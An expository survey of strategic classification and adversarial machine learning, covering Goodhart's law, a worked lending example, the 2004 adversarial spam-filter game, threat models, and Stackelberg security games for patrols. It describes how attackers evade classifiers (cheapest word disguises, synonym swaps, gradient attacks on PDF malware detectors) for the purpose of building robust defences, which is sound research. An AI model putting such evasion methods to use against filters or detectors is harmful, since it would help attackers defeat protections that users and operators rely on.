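# Strategic decision makers and strategic subjects in machine learning: robustness as a game, and what security research contributed

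## Classifiers whose subjects respond to them

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to a category. It takes a list of *features*, which are recorded facts about the case (income, past repayments, the words in a message), and returns a *label*, the category. A bank might use one to accept or refuse loan applicants, a university to screen applications, and an email service to filter spam. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the function to *training data*, past cases for which someone has already recorded the correct label. The *decision maker*, the party that chooses the classifier, then applies it to new cases.

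Using a classifier fitted to old cases on new ones relies on the assumption that both come from the same source. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) states the assumption more precisely. Every pair of features and label is an independent draw from one probability distribution, the cases the classifier is later used on come from that same distribution, and the relation between features and label stays the same. If this holds, developers have a simple way to estimate the error rate in use. They set some labelled cases aside, fit the classifier to the rest, and count its mistakes on the cases they set aside. The statistician David Hand, quoted in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), thought the assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

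A classifier can fail when people know they are being judged and change what they do in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example. Studies have found that a student's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office that trained a classifier on past students would find that number very useful. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can buy books that nobody will read, which leaves the child no better prepared. The office correctly found a real correlation in the training data, but the correlation breaks down because using it for admissions gives parents a reason to buy books just to raise the number.

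Hardt and colleagues call this behaviour *gaming*, and use the word for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Here it means changing one's features without changing the quality the classifier is meant to detect. The *decision subject*, who does the gaming, is the person or firm that the decision maker classifies.

### A shift that the classifier itself causes

Researchers call changes in a distribution *drift* or distribution shift. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) mentions film viewers whose tastes change with age, slang that comes and goes, and interest in advertisements for winter boots, which varies with the seasons. That interest would vary whatever model the boot seller used. But parents who fill an attic with books to help a child get admitted are responding to the classifier, and an admissions office that ignored books would give them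 no reason to do so.

In *Adversarial Classification*, an early paper written with spam filters in mind, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that learning methods built for drift let the process that generates the data change over time, but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself".

A little notation makes the difference exact. Write $D$ for the distribution of cases and $\mathrm{Err}(f, D)$ for the share of cases from $D$ that a classifier $f$ gets wrong. Ordinary learning looks for an $f$ that makes $\mathrm{Err}(f, D)$ small, and $D$ stays fixed while it looks. If people respond to the classifier, the distribution depends on $f$ too, so the error that the decision maker will live with is

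$$\mathrm{Err}(f, D(f)).$$

The classifier now appears twice. A better fit to the data already in hand deals with the first appearance only.

This matters in practice because, as *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) points out, the usual remedy for drift is to collect fresh data and *retrain* (fit the classifier again). Retraining is sensible for winter boots, since customers do not plan their need for boots around the seller's model. It is much less obviously a remedy for admissions, because each new classifier changes the distribution again.

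The function that maps each classifier to the distribution it produces is called the *distribution map*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, use *performativity* for the broader phenomenon of predictions that influence what they predict. Many cases of performativity involve no gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers take the road that it jams, although nobody was trying to influence the forecast.

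Their bank example contains both kinds of effect. A customer whom the model rates as risky may get a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This effect is performative, but the customer has done nothing except borrow on worse terms. Customers may also change their payment patterns to look safer. Only this second effect is strategic, in the sense that someone with a goal has worked out what the classifier rewards and acted on it.

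The strategic account does not fit every classifier, because people can respond only to a rule they can anticipate, and only by changing things that are still open to them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lists tax compliance, adherence to regulations and eligibility for benefits as settings where the account fits. It does not fit past criminal history or medical diagnoses, because no incentive can now alter them. In a mixed case, a lender might use both an applicant's age, which is fixed, and their bank balance, which a friend's transfer could raise for a week. The strategic account would then apply only to the balance.

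### How the problem reached machine learning

Economists encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to a 1928 work by Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that such forecasting could not work with statistics and economic theory alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast could in principle still be accurate. Suppose that publishing a forecast $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1 causes the outcome $R(\hat{y})$, also between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the published forecast comes true. Machine learning did not adopt these ideas; its usual formulation, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner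 describe it, assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the source of the data.

The idea that did spread was *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, it says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's 1975 wording was about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

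They also show that the one phrase covers at least four mechanisms, and the books example helps to tell them apart:

- *Regressional*: a school that picks the households with the most books also picks up noise, such as families who inherited a library. Nobody has to react for this to happen.
- *Extremal*: a correlation that holds between ten books and five hundred may fail at twenty thousand.
- *Causal*: the decision maker's own intervention cuts the link, as when the school posts free books to every home and then goes on counting them.
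- *Adversarial*: someone else, with goals of their own, acts on the measure.

Strategic classification is about the mechanism that Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial. The name is a little unfortunate, because they require only that an agent's goals differ from the decision maker's, which is as true of an ambitious parent as of a spammer. The two may call for different defences, and the shared label tends to obscure this.

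*Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by Goodhart himself, studies a statistician whose training data are clean but whose future subjects will alter their features at a known cost. For certain forms of that cost, Hennessy and Goodhart derive a prediction rule that manipulation cannot spoil. They judge each candidate rule on the training data as people would have altered them in response to that rule. In the notation above, they compare candidates by their error on $D(f)$ rather than on $D$.

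Two developments made the law pressing for computer scientists. One was that classifiers had moved into decisions that people care about enough to act on. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, names hiring, loan approvals, college admissions and probation rulings, and describes the responses: applicants open additional credit accounts before asking for a loan, retake standardized tests, or switch schools to improve their class rank. (Some responses are real improvement, such as studying more, and a decision maker would hardly want to discourage those.)

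The other was the demand for transparency. Institutions had traditionally kept their rules secret to prevent gaming, a practice that Hardt and colleagues note was already a major concern in credit scoring. They thought secrecy was a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from the decisions they produce. They also wrote in 2015 that transparency was desirable in itself and that regulation required it for some public uses. So they asked how accurate a classifier could be if everyone was free to inspect it, while allowing that the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

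### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A decision maker who expects a response and a subject who makes one each take the other's choices into account. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. It describes them by their *players*, the actions open to each player, and *payoffs*, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. Here the players are the decision maker, who chooses a classifier, and the decision subject, who chooses whether to change some features. The decision maker's payoff is usually accuracy. The subject's payoff is the value of the decision minus the *manipulation cost*, the cost of changing the features.

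A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If a parent knows that fifty more books will secure a place, buying them is a best response when the place is worth more to the parent than the books cost.

In a *zero-sum game*, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Early work on adversaries in machine learning used zero-sum games. Hardt and colleagues object that these fit their own problem badly, because when a good college admits a good student, both benefit.

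A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no such pair if both players pick a fixed move, since at least one of them could always gain by switching. It has one when both players choose each move with probability one third. A strategy that chooses moves at random with stated probabilities is called a *mixed strategy*.

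In a *Stackelberg game*, a *leader* commits to a strategy, and a *follower* observes it and gives a best response. The definition of Nash equilibrium, by contrast, does not specify who moves first. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do. A published admissions rule has the same structure, because the office announces the rule and the parents then respond. An office that understands this will choose its rule with their response in mind.

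### A lending example

A small example shows how much damage an unforeseen response can do. A lender gives each applicant a credit score between 0 and 1. Scores are uniformly distributed, so a tenth of applicants score between 0.3 and 0.4. Applicants whose original score is 0.5 or above are qualified, meaning they will repay, and the rest are not.

The lender has old records from a time when nobody was trying to influence the score. It finds that a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups with zero error, both on the training data and on held-out records from the same period, and it publishes the rule.

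Now the applicants. A loan is worth 1 to each of them and a refusal 0. Raising one's score costs 4 per unit, so a rise of 0.1 costs 0.4. An applicant with original score $x$ who presents a score $x' \geq x$ therefore has the payoff

$$u(x, x') = \begin{cases} 1 - 4(x' - x) & \text{if } x' \geq 0.5, \\ -4(x' - x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Raising the score does not improve the applicant's ability to repay, so every rise is gaming. An applicant will spend at most 1 to obtain something worth 1, and a rise costs 4 per unit, so no applicant raises their score by more than 0.25. Those who do raise it stop at exactly 0.5, the threshold, because going further would waste money.

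| Original score | Qualified? | Cost of reaching 0.5 | Payoff from presenting 0.5 or above | Best response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | no | 1.20 | −0.20 | stay | refused, correctly |
| 0.30 | no | 0.80 | 0.20 | move to 0.5 | accepted, wrongly |
| 0.45 | no | 0.20 | 0.80 | move to 0.5 | accepted, wrongly |
| 0.70 | yes | 0 | 1.00 | stay | accepted, correctly |

Everyone from 0.25 up now gets a loan. (At exactly 0.25 the cost equals the gain. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent subject stays put, but a single point has zero probability here, so the tie does not affect the result.) The applicants between 0.25 and 0.5, a quarter of the population, are unqualified but accepted. The rule made no mistakes when it was tested, but its error is now 25%, and one in three loans goes to somebody who will not repay. The applicants who moved spend 0.5 each on average, half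 of what the loan is worth to them, on a change that does not make them more creditworthy.

There are also no presented scores between 0.25 and 0.5, and a quarter of all applicants present exactly 0.5, the lender's threshold. A recession might lower scores across the board, but it would not cluster them at the threshold. If the lender had published a threshold of 0.6, the cluster would be at 0.6 and would include applicants whose original scores were as low as 0.35. This dependence of the score distribution on the lender's rule is the simplest form of $D(f)$.

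The example's assumptions favor the theory. Every applicant knows the threshold, calculates correctly, and faces the same cost and gain, and the lender could have worked all this out in advance. Real applicants differ in their knowledge of the threshold, their ability to calculate, and their costs and gains.

The threshold of 0.5 and the applicants' responses to it do not form a Nash equilibrium, because the applicants are giving their best response but the lender is not. Given the scores applicants now present, the lender would make no errors if it refused everyone at exactly 0.5 and accepted everyone above it. This would work only until the applicants noticed, since those at 0.5 need only raise their presented scores slightly to be accepted.

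## Spam filters against spammers: the first adversary games

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues worked out a countermove for spam filters, similar to the one the lender could make against the applicants gathered at its threshold. Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field from that paper in *Wild Patterns*, their survey of attacks on machine learning.

Spam was a natural place to start because spammers and filter designers were already reacting to each other. Fawcett (2003) recalls in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which simple filters could catch. When filters began to scan the body of the message for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra". Engineers updated the filters by hand in response to each trick. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of this work by calculating the spammer's best way to disguise a message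 and adjusting the filter to it.

### Two players with separate payoffs

One player is the operator, who chooses the filter. The other is the spammer, who can alter spam after the operator has trained the filter but cannot touch anyone else's mail. Each has their own utilities and their own costs. The operator may have to pay to measure a feature. This costs almost nothing for words in an email, though it could cost a great deal in counter-terrorism, where measurement can take staff and equipment. The spammer pays to change a feature. In their experiments Dalvi and colleagues used these payoffs, before subtracting the cost of any disguise:

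| Event | Operator | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The penalties are large because losing a real message is much worse than seeing one more advertisement. With a penalty of 10, blocking a message is worthwhile only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

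The filter is a *naive Bayes* classifier, which was then the standard choice for spam. It estimates from the training data how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words as independent of each other within each class. Taking logarithms turns the product of these probabilities into a sum. If $+$ stands for spam and $-$ for legitimate mail, a message $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets the score

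$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid +)}{P(x_i \mid -)},$$

and the filter blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold $t$, here $\log 5.5$. A word that is common in spam raises the score, and a word that is common in legitimate mail lowers it.

### The cheapest disguise

A spammer whose message scores above the threshold must lower the score by at least $s(x) - t$. Each possible change has a cost and lowers the score by some amount. The spammer looks for the set of changes that achieves the required reduction at the lowest total cost, and uses it only if that cost is less than 20, the value of a delivered message.

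If every added word has the same cost, the spammer can start with the word most typical of legitimate mail and work down the list. The problem is harder when costs differ. Suppose the gap is 4 and each added character has a cost of 0.1. Adding "syntax" lowers the score by 3 at a cost of 0.6, while "vowel" and "idiom" each lower it by 2 at a cost of 0.5. "Syntax" lowers the score most per character, but a spammer who starts with it still needs one of the other words, which brings the total cost to 1.1. Adding "vowel" and "idiom" instead closes the gap at a cost of 1.0.

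This is a version of the *knapsack problem*, which involves choosing items with different weights and values to get the best total. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues therefore rounded the score reductions to whole steps. Their algorithm finds the easiest way to achieve each reduction using only the first word, then the first two, and so on, reusing the earlier answers. With fine enough steps, the result can be as close to the optimum as one likes.

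### How the operator corrects for it

Write $A(x)$ for the message the spammer sends in place of $x$. This is the cheapest disguise if the plain filter would block $x$ and the disguise is worth its cost, and otherwise it is $x$ itself. The operator never sees $x$, only the message $x'$ that arrives. Legitimate mail is unchanged, so the operator has to correct just one quantity, the probability of seeing $x'$ given that the message is spam:

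$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid +).$$

The sum runs over every original spam message that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, plus $x'$ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged. The operator replaces the old number with this sum and again picks the decision with the higher expected payoff.

Suppose a combination of words occurs in ten legitimate messages and one spam message. The plain filter delivers all eleven. Now suppose the same combination is also the easiest disguise for 99 other spam messages. A message containing it is then ten times as likely to be spam as legitimate, which is above 5.5, so the corrected filter blocks the combination. The filter loses ten legitimate messages, but the operator's payoffs justify that loss. The easiest disguises tend to land just below the filter's threshold, much as the applicants in the lending example gathered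 at 0.5.

The correction also works in the other direction. If a message looks like spam but could easily have been disguised, it is probably legitimate, because a rational spammer would have disguised it.

Adding up all the possible originals would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the sum that can be computed by considering only single-word changes, and found that the lower bound worked well enough in practice.

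### The Ling-Spam test

Their main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. An algorithm played the spammer in three ways. It added words at a cost of 1 each, added words at 0.1 per character, or replaced words with synonyms from a lexical database at a cost of 1 each. Since a delivered message was worth 20, it could change up to about twenty words. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the results were:

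| What the spammer did | Spam missed by plain naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter | Legitimate messages blocked (plain / aware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported | 2 / – |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

Adding words defeated the plain filter completely. The adversary-aware filter missed about as much spam under attack as the plain one had missed without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. The operator's average payoff per message with the plain filter was 0.93 on untouched mail and 0.66 once words were added, against 0.94 with the adversary-aware filter.

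Synonyms left more damage, but the 164 is not strictly comparable with the 94 because the synonym test represented text as a sequence of word positions instead of a list of words present or absent.

The attacker in these tests was the same algorithm that the corrected filter was designed to counter. The figure of 93 therefore measures how well an operator can undo a disguise they have predicted exactly, and it is much weaker evidence of how the filter would perform against a spammer who does something else.

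### Why repeated play went round in a circle

Because a spammer would keep adapting after the first move, Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds. This required an attack on the corrected filter, which was no longer a naive Bayes classifier. They had the spammer fit a new naive Bayes classifier to the corrected filter's decisions and attack that instead. This substitute was a reasonable target because it performed almost as well as the filter it imitated.

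When this game was played repeatedly on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words, it never settled. The operator's average payoff alternated between two values because each side was responding to the other's last move. Suppose "syntax" is typical of legitimate mail in the first round, so the spammer puts it in every message. The next classifier is trained on that mail, where the word is common in spam, so it no longer counts "syntax" as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer then drops the word and adds others. With "syntax" gone from spam, the classifier after that counts it as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to it.

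The game may still have an equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors does in mixed strategies. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where each change either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general question open. They doubted that anyone could compute the general answer. Even five words, each present or absent, allow 32 possible messages and $2^{32}$ possible filters, more than four billion. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) studied a related game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* and found that the defender has to randomise in equilibrium. They criticised the 2004 model for letting each player adapt only once.

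### What the players have to believe

The calculation assumes that each side knows all of the other's utilities and costs, and that the spammer also knows every probability in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely, but thought each side could make a rough guess. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption standard in game theory but unrealistic in security. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon studied spammers who have to learn about a filter by sending it test messages.

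A stranger assumption is that the spammer believes the operator still uses plain naive Bayes. The operator's correction is therefore the best reply to a spammer who has not noticed it. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that the adversary never responds to the robust filter. This makes the game hard to classify, because the follower in a Stackelberg game sees the leader's actual rule, whereas this spammer responds to one the operator has already dropped. It is as if the lender had published a threshold of 0.5 and then quietly refused everyone who presented exactly 0.5.

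The operator assumes that the spammer always uses the best disguise. If a message is obvious spam and its sender could easily have disguised it, the formula, taken literally, gives it zero probability of being spam, because no rational spammer would have sent it like that. The corrected filter lets the message through, so a spammer could beat it by not bothering with a disguise. Dalvi and colleagues noted that real adversaries often act suboptimally and listed the problem as future work.

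The method also needs training data in which no spam has been disguised. Such data would have been hard to find in 2004, because spammers had been disguising their messages for years.

Biggio and Roli object more broadly to game models of this type because security, unlike a board game, has no fixed rules, and real attackers may not have the objective the modeller assumed. They suggest checking afterwards whether attackers behaved as the model predicted.

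### Why the game was not zero-sum

This game is not zero-sum, although several of the early adversary games that soon followed it were. Dritsoula and colleagues leave it out of their list of nonzero-sum models, but its payoffs do not cancel. When a spam message is delivered, the spammer gains 20 and the operator loses 1. When a legitimate message is blocked, the operator loses at least 10 and the spammer gains nothing. Whatever the spammer spends on disguising messages also reduces the spammer's payoff without adding to the operator's.

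If both players moved at once, the game would have the same equilibria as a suitably constructed zero-sum game. Adding an amount to a player's payoff does not change that player's best response if the amount depends only on the opponent's choice. Here, the operator's results on legitimate mail depend only on the filter, and the spammer's spending depends only on the disguises, so each can be included in the other player's payoff without changing the equilibria. On spam itself, the two interests are exactly opposed once the spammer's payoffs are divided by ten. Dritsoula and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind for their own model. The equivalence fails when the operator has to commit first, because in the zero-sum version the operator would count the spammer's spending as a benefit and might accept a worse filter just to make disguises more expensive.

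Assuming a worst-case opponent can also reduce accuracy. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, report on their earlier work with two kinds of simulated attacker. The unrestricted attacker could move a malicious case anywhere in the feature space, while the restrained attacker had to keep it useful for its malicious purpose. Classifiers trained against the unrestricted attacker labelled too many cases malicious and lost accuracy when the actual attacks were mild, while those trained against the restrained attacker did well against both mild and severe attacks.

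### Stating the threat model

Because so much depends on what the attacker wants and can do, security researchers began to write down their assumptions about both in a standard form, the *threat model*. Marco Barreno and co-authors published an influential classification of attacks in 2006, and Biggio and Roli presented an extended version. A threat model has three parts.

The attacker's *goal* may be to get a bad case past the classifier (an integrity violation), to make the system useless for everybody (availability), or to extract private information (privacy). The attacker's *knowledge* may cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. An attack made with knowledge of all four is called *white-box*. An attacker who knows only some of them can often train a substitute classifier on similar data and attack that. Attacks also differ in the attacker's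 *capability*. In *evasion* the attacker alters only the cases that the finished classifier will judge, while in *poisoning* the attacker also tampers with the training data. For example, spammers can send spam full of ordinary words so that a filter trained on it starts to block ordinary mail. Dritsoula and colleagues count the 2004 paper among studies of poisoning, but it doesn't belong there because it assumes that the training data is clean.

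Once these parts are fixed, the attack is an optimisation problem in which the attacker uses what they know to find the permitted change that best serves their goal. The same questions apply to people no one would call attackers, such as the loan applicants in the earlier example.

| | Spammer in the 2004 game | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | have the message delivered | get the loan |
| Knowledge | every parameter of the plain filter | the threshold |
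| Capability | add or replace words, at a cost | raise the score, at 4 per unit |

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed the detector's resistance to its nonlinear form. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was in effect designed for linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and co-authors then wrote an attack that followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and it defeated nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

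Biggio and Roli therefore recommend reporting accuracy over a range of attack strengths instead of at a single strength. In the lending example, the published threshold of 0.5 has an error of 10% if raising one's score costs 10 per unit, 25% if it costs 4, and 50% if it costs 2. The more accurate of two classifiers on clean data may also be the less accurate one under a strong attack.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that researchers using the scheme often treat knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent. Similarly, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) describes all the commonly used cost functions as highly stylised.

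### When fewer features help the spammer

A poor cost function can lead a designer to choose the wrong filter. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed this for *feature selection*, the routine practice of keeping only the most informative features. Discarding the rest makes a classifier less likely to *overfit*, or learn chance patterns in the training data that will not recur.

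Suppose "money" and "cash" both suggest spam, and the designer keeps only "money" as a feature because it separates spam from legitimate mail slightly better. Dropping "cash" barely reduces the filter's accuracy on old mail, but a spammer can now replace "money" with "cash", and the filter has no feature for detecting the new word.

The usual cost function adds up the differences between the spammer's ideal message and the one sent, so replacing one word with another counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik grouped words that can stand in for each other, either synonyms or near-identical spellings such as "clearance" and "claerance", and assigned no cost to swaps within a group. The cost of evasion then dropped sharply, and it dropped further as the groups grew. A designer relying on the usual function would therefore underestimate how many spammers could evade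 the filter.

The experiments used emails from the energy company Enron, Ling-Spam, and a set of internet advertisements, and tested naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and a neural network. Each experiment varied the number of features (from 5 to 1,000 on the Enron data) and simulated an attacker with a limited budget for changes and for test queries. Without an attacker, the error typically stopped falling at some moderate number of features, where a designer would normally stop adding them. Under attack the best number tended to be higher, even with the usual cost function, and evasion could account for most of the remaining error. Substitution made the increase in error steeper.

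Li and Vorobeychik offered two remedies. The simpler one replaces each group of interchangeable words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present, so swapping "money" for "cash" does not change the feature. This often beat the game-based filters of Brückner and Scheffer, then the state of the art, on the Enron data. It did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error. The method also requires the designer to know in advance which words the spammer can exchange.

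The more elaborate remedy treats the problem as a Stackelberg game between one filter and many spammers. Each spam message in the training data represents a spammer who would ideally send exactly that message, and the designer looks for the filter with the lowest error after all the spammers have responded to it. An exact search would be far too slow, so Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spammers into 100 representative types and added possible attacks to the calculation a few at a time. In all their tests, the resulting filter had a lower error than the alternatives. It used more words as features when the simulated spammers could make more test queries.

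## Who moves first: simultaneous play, commitment and security patrols

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer responds to a filter that the operator has already replaced, whereas in Li and Vorobeychik's, spammers respond to the filter in use. In other models the two sides choose at the same moment, as in rock-paper-scissors. The order of moves can change which defence is best even when every payoff stays the same.

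### What a leader gains by committing

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the point with a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at once. Up gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does, so a sensible leader plays Up. The follower can work this out and plays Left. Up-Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1.

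Now suppose the leader commits to Down and the follower can see it. The follower gets 1 from Right and nothing from Left, so the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Down is worse for the leader against each possible reply, but committing to it changes the follower's reply and doubles the leader's payoff.

A mixed strategy does better still. If the leader plays Up with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Right is a best response as long as $p$ is at most ½. The leader then gets

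$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p,$$

which reaches 2.5 at $p = ½$. At that point the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Game theorists call a solution with this tie-breaking rule a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The rule is less generous than it looks. A leader who plays Up 49% of the time gets 2.49, and the follower then strictly prefers Right. The follower pays for the leader's gain, with an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of the 1 that Nash play or a commitment to Down would bring.

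To commit, a leader needs something that makes a later switch difficult, such as a law that holds a lender to its published criteria. An announcement alone is not enough, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would gain 1 by switching from Down to Up, and a follower who foresees the switch will play Left. The lender in the earlier example was similarly tempted to refuse everyone who had gathered at its threshold. If applicants expect that, the published threshold no longer guides what they do.

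If the leader can commit to any mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, committing gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader can always commit to the Nash strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to it. Korzhyk and colleagues credit the observation to Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. The guarantee does not hold if the leader can commit only to a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses to paper.

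The follower also has to see the commitment. If the leader plays the even mix but the follower, not seeing this, assumes Up and plays Left, the leader gets 0.5, half of what it would get from Nash play.

### Computing the best commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how hard it is to compute the best commitment. With two players and known payoffs, it is easy. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response, then picks the best of these strategies. Each search is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the problem to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

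In the small game this takes two steps. Left is a best response when $p$ is at least ½, and the leader's payoff is then $p$, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when $p$ is at most ½, and the leader can then get as much as 2.5. So the leader should get the follower to play Right. The method needs one linear program for each of the follower's actions, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the table. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in such games.

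The problem becomes NP-hard if the leader doesn't know which of several types of follower it faces, each with its own payoffs. The leader must then choose one mixed strategy to use against all of them, and even ten types with five actions each can combine their replies in nearly ten million ways. Adding a third player also makes the problem NP-hard.

Even with one known opponent, the table can be too large to write down. An agency with ten teams and a hundred sites has more than 17 trillion ways to choose which ten sites to cover. Researchers who wanted to plan real patrols needed a more compact description.

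### Guards, targets and random patrols

In a *security game*, a defender has too few guards, dogs or officers to cover every target, and an attacker chooses one to attack. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player when the target is covered and one for each when it is not. Covering a target must make an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the payoffs are otherwise unrestricted.

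The defender's plan then comes down to one number per target, the probability $c_i$ that somebody is covering target $i$. If an attack there is worth $U_i^{c}$ to the attacker when the target is covered and $U_i^{u}$ when it is not, the attacker expects

$$c_i\,U_i^{c} + (1-c_i)\,U_i^{u}.$$

A hundred sites now need a hundred numbers instead of 17 trillion.

In a simple example, one guard can be at either an airport terminal worth 2 or a car park worth 1. If the attacker chooses the unguarded place, the defender loses its value and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on the guarded place fails and both get 0, so the game is zero-sum. If the guard is at the terminal with probability $q$, the defender's expected loss is $2(1-q)$ from an attack on the terminal and $q$ from an attack on the car park.

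| Probability that the guard is at the terminal | Expected loss, terminal attacked | Expected loss, car park attacked | Attacker's best response | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | terminal | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | terminal | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | either | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | car park | 1 |

A guard who always stands at the terminal leaves an expected loss of 1, and so does a guard who tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between the two targets. The best plan makes both targets equally attractive to the attacker. If $q$ is the probability that the guard stands at the terminal, this requires $2(1-q) = q$, so $q = 2/3$ and the expected loss falls to 2/3.

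An attacker who learns from months of watching that the guard is at the terminal two days in three gains nothing from knowing it. But an attacker who finds out where the guard is today can attack the other place. The expected loss is then $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac43$, which is worse than if the guard had never left the terminal. The defender can therefore make the probabilities public but has to keep each day's draw secret. The same condition applies to randomised classifiers, which make some of their decisions by chance.

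Real security games are seldom zero-sum. An attacker may care about publicity or the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets in which planning for the worst case is a mistake. The attacker gets 1 for attacking an uncovered target and 0 for a covered one, so all three targets are worth the same to the attacker. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker, depending on the target, and 0 otherwise.

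For the best guarantee against any attack, the defender should cover the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which secures an expected payoff of 6/11 wherever the attacker goes. But the attacker only wants to avoid the guard, not to hurt the defender. A defender who knows this can cover all three targets equally, except for slightly less at the one where a capture is worth 3. The attacker will then go there, and the defender can expect almost 1, nearly twice the guaranteed payoff.

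### From airport checkpoints to air marshals

Security agencies adopted these games fairly quickly. An early deployment was ARMOR, a program that has run at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010). The airport's police can set up checkpoints on the roads to particular terminals and send dog teams to search the terminals for bombs. ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game and computes a random schedule on the assumption that an attacker will study it before striking.

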